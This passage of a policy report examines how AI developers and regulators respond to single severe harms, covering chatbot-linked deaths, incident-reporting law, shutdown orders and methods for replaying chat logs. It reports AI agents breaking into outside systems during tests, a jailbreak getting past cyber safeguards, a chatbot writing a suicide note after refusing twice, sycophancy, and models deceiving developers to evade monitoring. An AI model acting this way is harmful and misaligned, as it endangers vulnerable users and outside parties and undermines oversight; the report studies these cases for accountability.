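OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o's retirement did not mention any death or lawsuit. The model stayed in the API, which would make little sense if OpenAI had judged it too dangerous to serve. The lawsuits may have influenced the decision, but there is no public evidence that they did. It is therefore wrong to cite the retirement as a case of a company withdrawing a model because a user died.

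ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users that February, so even 0.1% of them would be more than 900,000 people. Fewer people used GPT-4o on any one day, but those who did had deliberately chosen an older model, many for its personality, and some may have been the people most attached to it.

### Character.AI and Sewell Setzer

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, most of them created by other users. Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, had sexualised conversations with a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024.

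His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. She alleged that over ten months it had drawn her son into an addictive product with no protections, and that he came to prefer the chatbot to real people. The judge let most of her claims proceed and rejected Character.AI's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech.

In October 2024, Character.AI announced pop-up messages that would direct users to a suicide prevention line when they typed certain words, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*. In December, it introduced a separate model for users under 18, designed to give fewer violent or sexual replies, Dataconomy (2024) reported. By then it faced several lawsuits, according to AFP's *Facing teen suicide suits, Character.AI rolls out safety measures* (2024).

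Character.AI announced a third step on 29 October 2025. It would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18 by 25 November, and until then it would limit their chats to two hours a day and gradually reduce that limit. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters, and adults could chat as before.

Character.AI said it banned teens from talking to its chatbots partly because of questions from regulators. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) describes a second case, in which two Texas families alleged that a chatbot had encouraged a 17-year-old to harm himself and had called killing his parents a reasonable response to limits on his screen time.

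Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called the ban a "good first step" but said Character.AI had not explained how it would check ages or help young users who depended on its chatbots cope with losing them. She also objected that the company had kept the features that create dependence, which can affect adults too. Any sudden halt of a companion chatbot raises the same concern about dependent users, and the shrinking time limit only partly addressed it.

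Character.AI banned open-ended chat for users under 18 about a year after the lawsuit. It could have acted sooner, because by December 2024 it was already sending those users to a different model. The age checks it relied on to do this were weak, but it could have used the same checks to block open-ended chat.

Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and four others. Google was a defendant because it had licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired its founders. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that the court filings contained no admission of liability and that the terms were not public. The settlement therefore does not establish whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death.

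Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026 and began looking for a buyer. It blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, also pointed to its trouble earning revenue, so the ban on minors was at most one of several causes.

### Tessa, Gemma and Grok

The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa to people at risk of an eating disorder. In spring 2023 the charity was about to close its telephone helpline, which made Tessa more prominent. On 29 May Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder, posted that Tessa had advised her to count calories and aim for weekly weight loss. The charity switched Tessa off the next day.

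Nobody is known to have been injured, but such advice can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. Researchers had designed Tessa to give only prewritten replies, but the company that hosted it later added generative AI, which could write new ones. Tessa did one job for one organisation, so switching it off did not take away any other service.

Google removed Gemma from AI Studio even more quickly. Senator Blackburn published her first letter about the model's false accusation on 31 October 2025, and Google announced the removal hours later, according to Whitwam (2025) in *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint*.

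Google had been warned before the letter. At a Senate hearing, Blackburn had questioned one of its representatives about false child abuse allegations that Gemma had made against her and Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn. Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) reported that Google defended itself by saying it had never meant Gemma to answer consumers' factual questions.

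Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, harmed people who might never have used it. When users of the social network X asked it to alter photographs of real people, it produced sexualised images of women and children. Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, reports that researchers found it was making thousands of these images an hour without the subjects' consent.

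By 9 January 2026 xAI had limited image generation to paying subscribers. The company reasoned that paying users are less anonymous and so less likely to abuse the tool. Critics called the measure "insulting" and "not effective", since anyone willing to pay could keep using it.

By 15 January X had blocked all users, including subscribers, from using the Grok account to edit real people into revealing clothing. It also promised to block the generation of such images wherever they were illegal. The Shortcut's *Grok will no longer make people wear bikinis when prompted* noted that the change followed weeks of protest. Several governments had also opened investigations, some of which Channels TV (2026) listed. TechSpot cited reports that the new block was easy to bypass. Grok's other functions stayed available throughout.

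### Did embarrassment bring faster action than death?

| Case | Harm | When the developer knew | Main response | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tessa | Dieting advice to people at risk of eating disorders | User's post, 29 May 2023 | Switched off, 30 May | 1 day | Withdrawn |
| Character.AI | Setzer's death, February 2024 | Lawsuit in October 2024, at the latest | Open-ended chat closed to minors, November 2025 | 13 months | Restricted |
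| GPT-4o update | Sycophantic replies | 27 April 2025 | Earlier version restored from 28 April | 1 to 2 days | Rolled back |
| GPT-4o | Raine's death, April 2025 | Lawsuit on 26 August 2025, at the latest | Parental controls, 29 September | 5 weeks | Left running, then retired for other stated reasons |
| Gemma | False accusation against a senator | Letter of 31 October 2025, at the latest | Removed from AI Studio the same day | Hours | Restricted |
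| Grok | Sexualised images of real people | Public protests, by early January 2026 | Image editing limited, 9 to 15 January | Weeks | Restricted |

The three fastest responses came in cases with no known death, and neither of the two deaths led a company to withdraw a model. Microsoft's quick withdrawal of Tay in March 2016 fits this pattern. But these are a few famous cases, and companies may have quietly withdrawn features after injuries that never became public.

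Much of the difference has an innocent explanation. Anyone can see from a screenshot that a chatbot made a false accusation or gave dieting advice. A death can have other causes, and most of the evidence may be in a private chat log. The company may also not hear of the death for months; 137 days passed between Raine's death and the lawsuit.

The fast responses were also easy to carry out. OpenAI could return to an earlier version. Gemma's users in AI Studio were mostly developers with other ways to access it, and Tessa had only one use. By contrast, Character.AI had no earlier version of its chatbots that was known to be safe for a lonely 14-year-old.

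Lawsuits may also slow companies down. Under California law, plaintiffs generally can't use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence. Since a 1974 ruling by the state's supreme court, however, they have been able to use such repairs in claims that a product was defective, and the Raines have made both kinds of claim. A company could therefore worry that withdrawing a model would help the family suing it. OpenAI still announced a series of new safeguards, so this worry can explain only part of the delay.

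Uncertainty about the cause of a death does not fully explain the delays at OpenAI and Character.AI, since both could have acted without resolving it. By August 2025, OpenAI had publicly described a weakness in its safeguards and had a better model in service, yet it kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for almost six more months. Character.AI had a way to separate minors from adults for most of a year before it stopped minors' open-ended chats.

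The Grok case is also hard to reconcile with the innocent explanation, but for different reasons. The images were public, Grok had clearly made them, and xAI could limit image editing without changing the rest of the chatbot. xAI still took weeks to do so, and its first step left the tool available to paying users.

The cost to the company fits these cases better. Open-ended chat was Character.AI's main product and image generation helped sell Grok subscriptions, while Google gave up very little by removing Gemma from a developer tool. This is an inference from a few cases, since none of the companies has published its reasons for acting when it did. It suggests that a developer should decide in advance what would make it withdraw a profitable feature, because it will be under pressure to find reasons to delay once someone has died.

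### Pauses in training and testing

In 2026 AI companies stopped some of their work after serious incidents, but that work was internal. During security tests that summer, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) broke into real systems belonging to other organisations. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it explained that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet.

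OpenAI, which also disclosed break-ins by its agents, paused some of its training in August. On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its models had taken further unintended actions on real websites. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Both companies kept serving customers, which was partly sensible. The break-ins happened in tests that gave the models unusual tasks and an internet connection they should not have had, so cutting that connection dealt with the immediate problem, while switching off a chatbot used for homework would not have.

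The pauses were also much less disruptive than withdrawing a product. Researchers lost time, but no customer lost a service, and the companies could restart the work when they chose. Uber's suspension of its test cars in 2018 was similar in that no passengers depended on the cars.

Even so, Anthropic stopped a whole category of testing over incidents whose impact it considered minimal. It did not need to show first that a particular person had been injured, or that a model was more to blame than the test set-up. OpenAI and Character.AI could have been as cautious with the features involved in the two deaths, for example by suspending very long conversations for minors while they investigated.

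### What the companies had promised

The leading developers' safety frameworks set their thresholds far above one death. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracked three kinds of capability that could cause such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

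An earlier version of OpenAI's framework had also tracked persuasion, which is closer to what the families allege. OpenAI moved that risk to other policies, such as its rules for how models should behave and how customers may use them. The 2025 version's commitment to stop applied to development. OpenAI would halt further work on a model if it reached the highest level of danger before the company had worked out adequate safeguards.

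Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the versions of late 2024 and 2025, made a more explicit promise about models already in use. If a deployed model turned out to need stronger safeguards than it had, and temporary measures could not contain the risk, Anthropic would withdraw it and substitute a less capable model until the safeguards were ready. The trigger was a dangerous capability, such as the ability to give someone substantial help in making a biological weapon. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

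Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, came closest to addressing this question in the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. It added a threshold for harmful manipulation, meaning a model's ability to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour during conversations. But the threshold applied to misuse that could cause harm "at severe scale", so a chatbot that worsened one user's despair would not reach it.

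None of these versions would have required a company to withdraw a model over a user's death alone. A company could still withdraw a model by choice, as all three do when they retire old ones. After the sycophancy rollback, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over a model's behaviour even when user tests look good. This is the nearest thing to a promise about vulnerable users, but it applies only to models the company has not yet released.

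## Who must be told, and who can order a halt

Under EU rules, the developer of a leading AI model must report a death within ten days of learning that the model was involved. California probably doesn't require a report of the same death, because legislators wrote its list of reportable incidents with catastrophes in mind.

The powers to halt a model vary even more. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had one written specifically for AI. Other authorities have relied on privacy law, consumer law, court orders and export controls, so their legal ground for halting a model may have little to do with the harm that worried them.

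### The EU's ten-day deadline

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to certain harms. These include a person's death or serious harm to their health, so one death is enough. The word "indirectly" means the definition could cover cases like Adam Raine's, in which the chatbot's role is disputed.

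The Act's best-known reporting duty, in Article 73, would still not cover most such deaths because it applies only to "high-risk" systems. That legal category includes uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, but not general conversation. In 2026 the EU also agreed to postpone the main high-risk rules until December 2027 or later.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

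The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns that phrase into deadlines:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health.

The company must report if it finds or reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm, but its first report can be incomplete. It must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

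The ten days start when the company becomes aware of the model's involvement. That is stricter than the American rule for cars, where the countdown starts when the company decides that a defect exists. But companies often hear of a death late, and the Code doesn't specify whether a company is "aware" when only its software has flagged a user's messages. Under the Code, companies are expected to look for incidents, for example in police reports, news coverage and social media posts.

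The Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, but still has the basic duty under Article 55. Developers have until August 2027 to make models launched before 2 August 2025 comply. GPT-4o launched in 2024, so a death involving it could fall outside the duty until then.

### Why California and New York would probably not hear of one death

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, meaning models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

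The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to the weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

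A user's suicide after long conversations involves no stolen weights and usually no deception of the developer. It also doesn't meet the definition of a catastrophic risk. That definition requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and it covers only certain actions by the model, such as helping to make a biological weapon.

Loss of control is the only incident type on SB 53's reporting list that could plausibly cover severe harm to one user. A family's lawyer could argue that a chatbot which broke its own safety rules was out of its developer's control. SB 53 doesn't define the phrase, but it more naturally describes a model that evades attempts to direct or stop it. The 24-hour rule applies only to incidents already on the list, so it wouldn't require a developer to report other harms.

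Even a large number of deaths might not count as catastrophic harm under the state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares state and federal texts, notes that the state laws require the harm to arise from a "single incident". If 60 people died after separate conversations over a year, the developer could say there were 60 incidents, each far below the threshold.

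New York's RAISE Act has similar definitions and a shorter deadline of 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Another California law, SB 243, deals directly with companion chatbots and suicide. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027 they must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, but they will not have to report individual deaths.

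| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | Does one user's death count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | AI Office | 10 days for a death | Yes, if the company reasonably suspects its model |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | National authority | 10 days for a death | Yes, but only for high-risk systems |
| SB 53 | California Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Probably not |
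| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | New York State | 72 hours | Probably not |

A drug company that learned of a comparable death would have to report it within 15 days even if it doubted that its medicine was the cause. American AI developers have no such duty, but they must preserve evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. A chatbot company must therefore stop any automatic deletion of the user's conversations, and it should also keep the model version and system prompt that produced them.

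### The European Commission's power over models

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 93 it can ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Act uses the word "request", but a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. "Recall" is also a stronger word here than in American car law, because the Act's definition for AI systems includes disabling their use.

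Article 93 sets no minimum number of deaths. It allows these measures "where necessary and appropriate", and the Commission can first evaluate the model and talk to the developer, or accept binding commitments instead. Most of the Commission's powers over models concern systemic risk, meaning harm that can spread widely across the EU. One unexplained death would therefore be a weak basis for a withdrawal, while a death that exposed a weakness in all long conversations would be a much stronger one. The FAA similarly asks whether other aircraft share an unsafe condition.

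The Act also lets national authorities order companies to correct, withdraw or recall AI systems that present a risk. When one company makes both the model and the chatbot, as OpenAI does, the AI Office itself can use a national authority's powers.

### Italy's data-protection orders

Italy stopped two chatbots in 2023, before the AI Act applied, under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The GDPR lets a data-protection authority temporarily or permanently ban a company from processing personal data. A chatbot cannot reply without processing what people type, so such a ban fully halts it in the authority's country.

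In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, to stop processing Italian users' data. It acted without waiting for a death, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people and the lack of any real age check.

At the end of March the Garante issued a similar order against OpenAI. It objected to the use of personal data for training and the lack of age checks, among other things. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding clearer privacy notices, a way to object to training on personal data, and a step asking users to confirm their age.

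These orders were quick, but the changes that ended the ChatGPT ban were mostly about privacy. Nobody had to show that the chatbot now answered suicidal users better. A privacy regulator could stop a model within days of a death if it found a breach of data law, but the company might then fix the breach without changing the dangerous behaviour.

### Consumer law and court orders

US federal and state laws forbid unfair or deceptive business practices. A company that sells a chatbot as safe while knowing that its safeguards fail may be breaking these laws, whether or not anyone has died. The remedies can include a ban. In December 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to stop using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, after the Federal Trade Commission alleged that its system had wrongly marked customers as likely shoplifters. But Rite Aid had stopped using the system years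 earlier, so the ban did little to prevent immediate harm.

Courts can act faster by issuing an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. To get a temporary injunction before trial, a plaintiff generally must show that they are likely to win, that they would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair, and that the order would serve the public interest.

A San Francisco court issued a very narrow order of this kind in April 2026. A woman had sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions and that he had used it to harass her. Her requests included cutting off his access, preventing him from opening new accounts and telling her if he tried to return, according to *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a hearing on 6 May, according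 to *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026).

The order came the week after the woman sued, partly because it required little of OpenAI, which had already suspended the account. Every other user kept access to the service. A family that asks a judge to switch off a whole model has a much harder case, because the judge must also consider the people who depend on it.

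### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown

The US government's order to Anthropic on 12 June 2026 went much further, and no judge had to approve it first. The Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict which technology foreigners may receive. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order an escalation in the use of such controls on leading AI models.

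Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm Eastern time and announced the shutdown that evening. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* pointed out that the order barred only foreign nationals, so it did not require a general shutdown. A company with reliable nationality checks might have been able to keep serving Americans. Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers to consider whether they need such checks.

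#### What the government and Anthropic disagreed about

The letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Fable 5 was built on the more powerful Mythos model, and those safeguards were meant to keep users from its strongest hacking abilities.

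The technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. The company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

Anthropic also objected to the standard the order implied. Its testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. But Anthropic believed that no developer can currently prevent every narrow jailbreak. It argued that withdrawing a model over a single narrow jailbreak would, if applied as a rule, "essentially halt all new model deployments" at every leading developer.

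That argument is sound but incomplete. A regulator can't use a test that every product fails to decide which ones to withdraw. A rule to withdraw any chatbot that has ever given a dangerous reply to a vulnerable person would have the same problem, because every chatbot with enough users will probably give one.

The government could answer that a small gap in the safeguards matters more when the model is more dangerous. Whether that applied to Fable 5 depends on what the jailbreak could do. The most detailed public account of the jailbreak comes from Anthropic, which wanted the order lifted.

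The FAA's order on the MD-11 specified what owners had to do before their aircraft could fly again. Anthropic got a letter without specifics and had to work out from conversations with officials what it had to fix. The company did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

#### Criticism of both sides

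Some critics suspected that a grudge against Anthropic was behind the June order. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company challenged the label in court. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, wrote on X that he could not tell whether the June order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness, but that it was "simply cartoonish" either way, Kahn reported. Ball also found it odd that a government that favours selling advanced chips to China would keep British users from American models.

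Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, thought the order might persuade Chinese-born researchers to leave American companies and make investors doubt that those companies were safe investments.

Others blamed Anthropic's marketing. The company had described Mythos as too dangerous for broad release, then promoted Fable 5 by stressing the safeguards that contained it. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, argued that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it. There is some truth in this, but it would be bad if developers learned to say less about their models' dangers, and regulators who punish companies for such warnings will get fewer of them.

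#### How access returned

The models came back in stages. About two weeks after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that talks with Anthropic had made significant progress and that the company could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026), but Fable 5 remained unavailable.

The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after the shutdown, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes how customers regained Fable 5 on 1 July through the API, the coding tool Claude Code and other platforms Anthropic controls. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse and cooperate more closely with the government, MeriTalk reported.

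### Florida's request for an injunction

Florida is trying to restrict OpenAI through the courts. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued the company and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026 under the state's deceptive and unfair trade practices law, and accused them of creating a public nuisance. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) summarised the allegations, which include that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, helped users plan killings and gave instructions to children considering suicide.

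On 28 September Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary injunction. Stan (2026), in *Florida asks a court to stop OpenAI building new AI models*, listed the orders he wants. OpenAI would have to:

- stop developing new models unless they have independent safety guardrails;
- keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT;
- stop collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards;
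- stop misrepresenting how safe, reliable and accurate ChatGPT is;
- stop ChatGPT from using first-person, human-like language and from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

Adults could go on using ChatGPT, so even a complete victory for Florida would fall short of a full halt.

#### Florida's grounds

Much of the motion is about AI agents. It attributes a break-in at the model-sharing site Hugging Face and attempted hacks of US government websites to OpenAI's agents. It also cites a news report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour by models. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that most of the incidents investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm.

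On children, the motion alleges that OpenAI breaks federal privacy law and does too little to keep minors from using ChatGPT.

Florida also cites the industry's own warnings. The motion quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined OpenAI's board, on the risk of a catastrophic loss of control in the very near term. It also cites a letter in which 1,300 AI industry employees called for an enforced slowdown if one proved necessary. Florida argues that the defendants have "publicly endorsed" the injunction it wants. The motion describes OpenAI as "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand of man", as quoted in Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026).

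#### OpenAI's reply and the state of the case

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". He added that the company would work with Florida and other states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". By then OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

Pusateri's second point is a good answer to the claim that OpenAI has endorsed the injunction, because a company can sincerely support a slowdown that binds everyone while opposing one that applies only to itself.

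The proposed ban on new models would not help someone who is already talking to the current one, and it could delay a safer replacement. The requests about minors and about prolonging conversations are much closer to what the bereaved families describe.

No court has yet granted the injunction. The latest ruling came in September, when a federal judge found that the court lacked jurisdiction over Florida's claims and sent the suit back to state court, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). In mid-November, Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* still listed the motion as under deliberation.

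In August 2025 a federal judge denied a similar request from Uthmeier, refusing to order Snapchat to comply with Florida's law limiting children's social media accounts because the law was probably unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court* (2025). An appeals court later allowed Florida to enforce the law while litigation continued. The OpenAI case rests on different laws and is before a state judge, but an order that kept every minor in Florida off ChatGPT would raise some of the same free speech questions.

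### EU product liability from 9 December 2026

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it more expensive to leave a dangerous model running, though it gives nobody the power to halt one. Member states must apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI that people use over the internet, so an injured person can claim compensation for harm caused by a defect without proving that the company was negligent. The damage it covers includes death and medically recognised harm to mental health.

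Several of its rules would matter in a case like the Raines':

- A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If technical complexity makes a defect or its link to the harm excessively difficult to prove, the family needs to show only that it is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.
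- The company remains liable for defects that arise after launch while the software is under its control, including those caused by a missing safety update.

The last rule suits hosted models because the developer controls them for as long as they run. A company that knew its safeguards weakened in long conversations could struggle to defend leaving them unrepaired for months. However, the directive also lets courts consider a recall or other safety measure when deciding whether a product was defective. A developer might therefore worry, as in California, that halting its model would help the people suing it.

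Models already on the market on 9 December stay under the 1985 rules, which never clearly covered software. A substantial modification can bring an older model under the new rules.

### Three proposals in Congress

Congress had passed no law on withdrawing dangerous AI models by early December 2026, but members had made three major proposals. All three, compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026), would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of leading models and let the government block dangerous ones. If one passed, a future order like the one in June would be backed by a law written for that purpose.

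The FRONTIER Act is the most developed proposal. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July, using the core of an earlier draft called the Great American AI Act. The July version would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Trahan's later revision sets no binding federal safety standards.

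The other two would go further. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, as the FDA does for medicines. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. "Third parties" more clearly describes strangers whose websites a model hacks than the model's own users.

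After a single death, the definition of a reportable incident may matter more than any of these powers, because a regulator can't act on a death it never hears about. The Great American AI Act draft defined reportable incidents more broadly than the state laws. Future of Privacy Forum notes that it dropped the "single incident" condition from its definition of catastrophic risk and did not require actual harm before an event became reportable. But DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could have overridden three state laws on leading AI developers. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws.

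## Judging what one severe harm shows

After a user's death, the chat log is usually the best evidence about the model. The death alone proves little, because among more than a billion users some will die by suicide every day whatever the product does. A death that followed a clearly dangerous reply is much stronger evidence, and a second such death can make it very likely that the model has a recurring fault.

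An investigator has to work out whether the model contributed to the harm, whether the number of deaths is itself a warning, how often the harm is likely to recur, and whether other users are exposed to the same cause.

### What a chat log can settle

Sophie Rottenberg's log is nearly 1,800 pages long. Chatterjee reports that Rottenberg mostly used ChatGPT as an assistant, for recipes and job applications, but had also used a popular Reddit prompt to set it up as a therapist called Harry. When she disclosed suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT advised her to seek professional help and gave her a crisis line's number. It refused her first two requests for a suicide note but wrote one when she asked a third time.

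The note is a specific failure that anyone can confirm by reading the log. Omissions are harder to judge. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, thought ChatGPT had answered Rottenberg's requests without responding to her state of mind and had never explored why she would not confide in her therapist. Other experts might disagree about what it should have written. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians asked to rate replies to people in distress agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

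Investigators need the whole log, because selected excerpts can make the model look careful or reckless. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) adds that risks can build up over weeks in ways that no single reply reveals, although it cautions that the reported suicides do not establish causation. Even a complete log does not show what the person did next, and nobody knows whether Rottenberg called the crisis line.

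In some cases, fewer steps separate the model's output from the death. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by the parents of a woman with epilepsy. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medicine that was keeping her alive. Doctors could compare such a schedule with medical guidance, and records might show whether she followed it and whether a seizure killed her.

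### Replaying the conversation

A log contains only one of the many replies that the model could have given at each point. To find out whether the dangerous one was a fluke, engineers can replay the conversation:

1. Take the log up to the user's message just before the dangerous reply.
2. Restore the model version, system prompt, settings and stored memory from that day.
3. Generate the next reply many times, say 2,000.
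4. Count the dangerous replies, with clinicians checking the grading.
5. Repeat from earlier points in the conversation, and with the user's messages slightly reworded.

If 30 of the 2,000 replies are dangerous, the rate is 1.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 2.1%. If none are, the rate is probably below 0.15% but may not be zero. Larger samples can detect rarer faults. OpenAI calculates that a sample of 100,000 replies has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a behaviour whose true rate is about 0.003%.

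A model that rarely gives dangerous replies can still endanger someone in a long conversation. If each reply had a 0.2% chance of being dangerous, independently of the others, someone who received 300 replies would have a 45% chance of getting at least one dangerous reply.

The fifth step is necessary because the model's earlier replies may have helped bring the conversation to that point. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed real conversations from 18 people who reported delusions and psychological harm after using chatbots. When the researchers included 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. The researchers chose these conversations because they were harmful, so the rates do not apply to ordinary use.

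Small changes in a request's wording can greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had one model paraphrase 309 harmful requests, 25 times each, and tested the paraphrases on other models. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated chance of less than one in a million of giving a harmful answer, but one paraphrase of the request raised that chance to 19%.

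A chatbot's failure rate can also change with what a user says next. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated 32,555 conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots. When the simulated teenager pushed back on an answer, failures involving diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points in more than 80% of the chatbots, unless they had special instructions about teenage users. A replay that uses only the dead person's exact words could therefore miss a much higher failure rate in nearly identical conversations.

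### Why a replay can give the wrong rate

The same model can behave differently in an app and through the API. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, with another AI model playing a troubled user. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT, and it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often in ChatGPT as through the API. GPT-5 showed a smaller difference, with more harmful behaviour in ChatGPT. An outside expert who replays a log through the API could therefore make the product look either worse or better than it was.

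The date of a conversation also matters. In an August 2025 test through the API, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive. When Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API model that October, positive behaviour far outweighed negative. Their sample was small, but a change that large means a model's name alone doesn't identify what a user was talking to.

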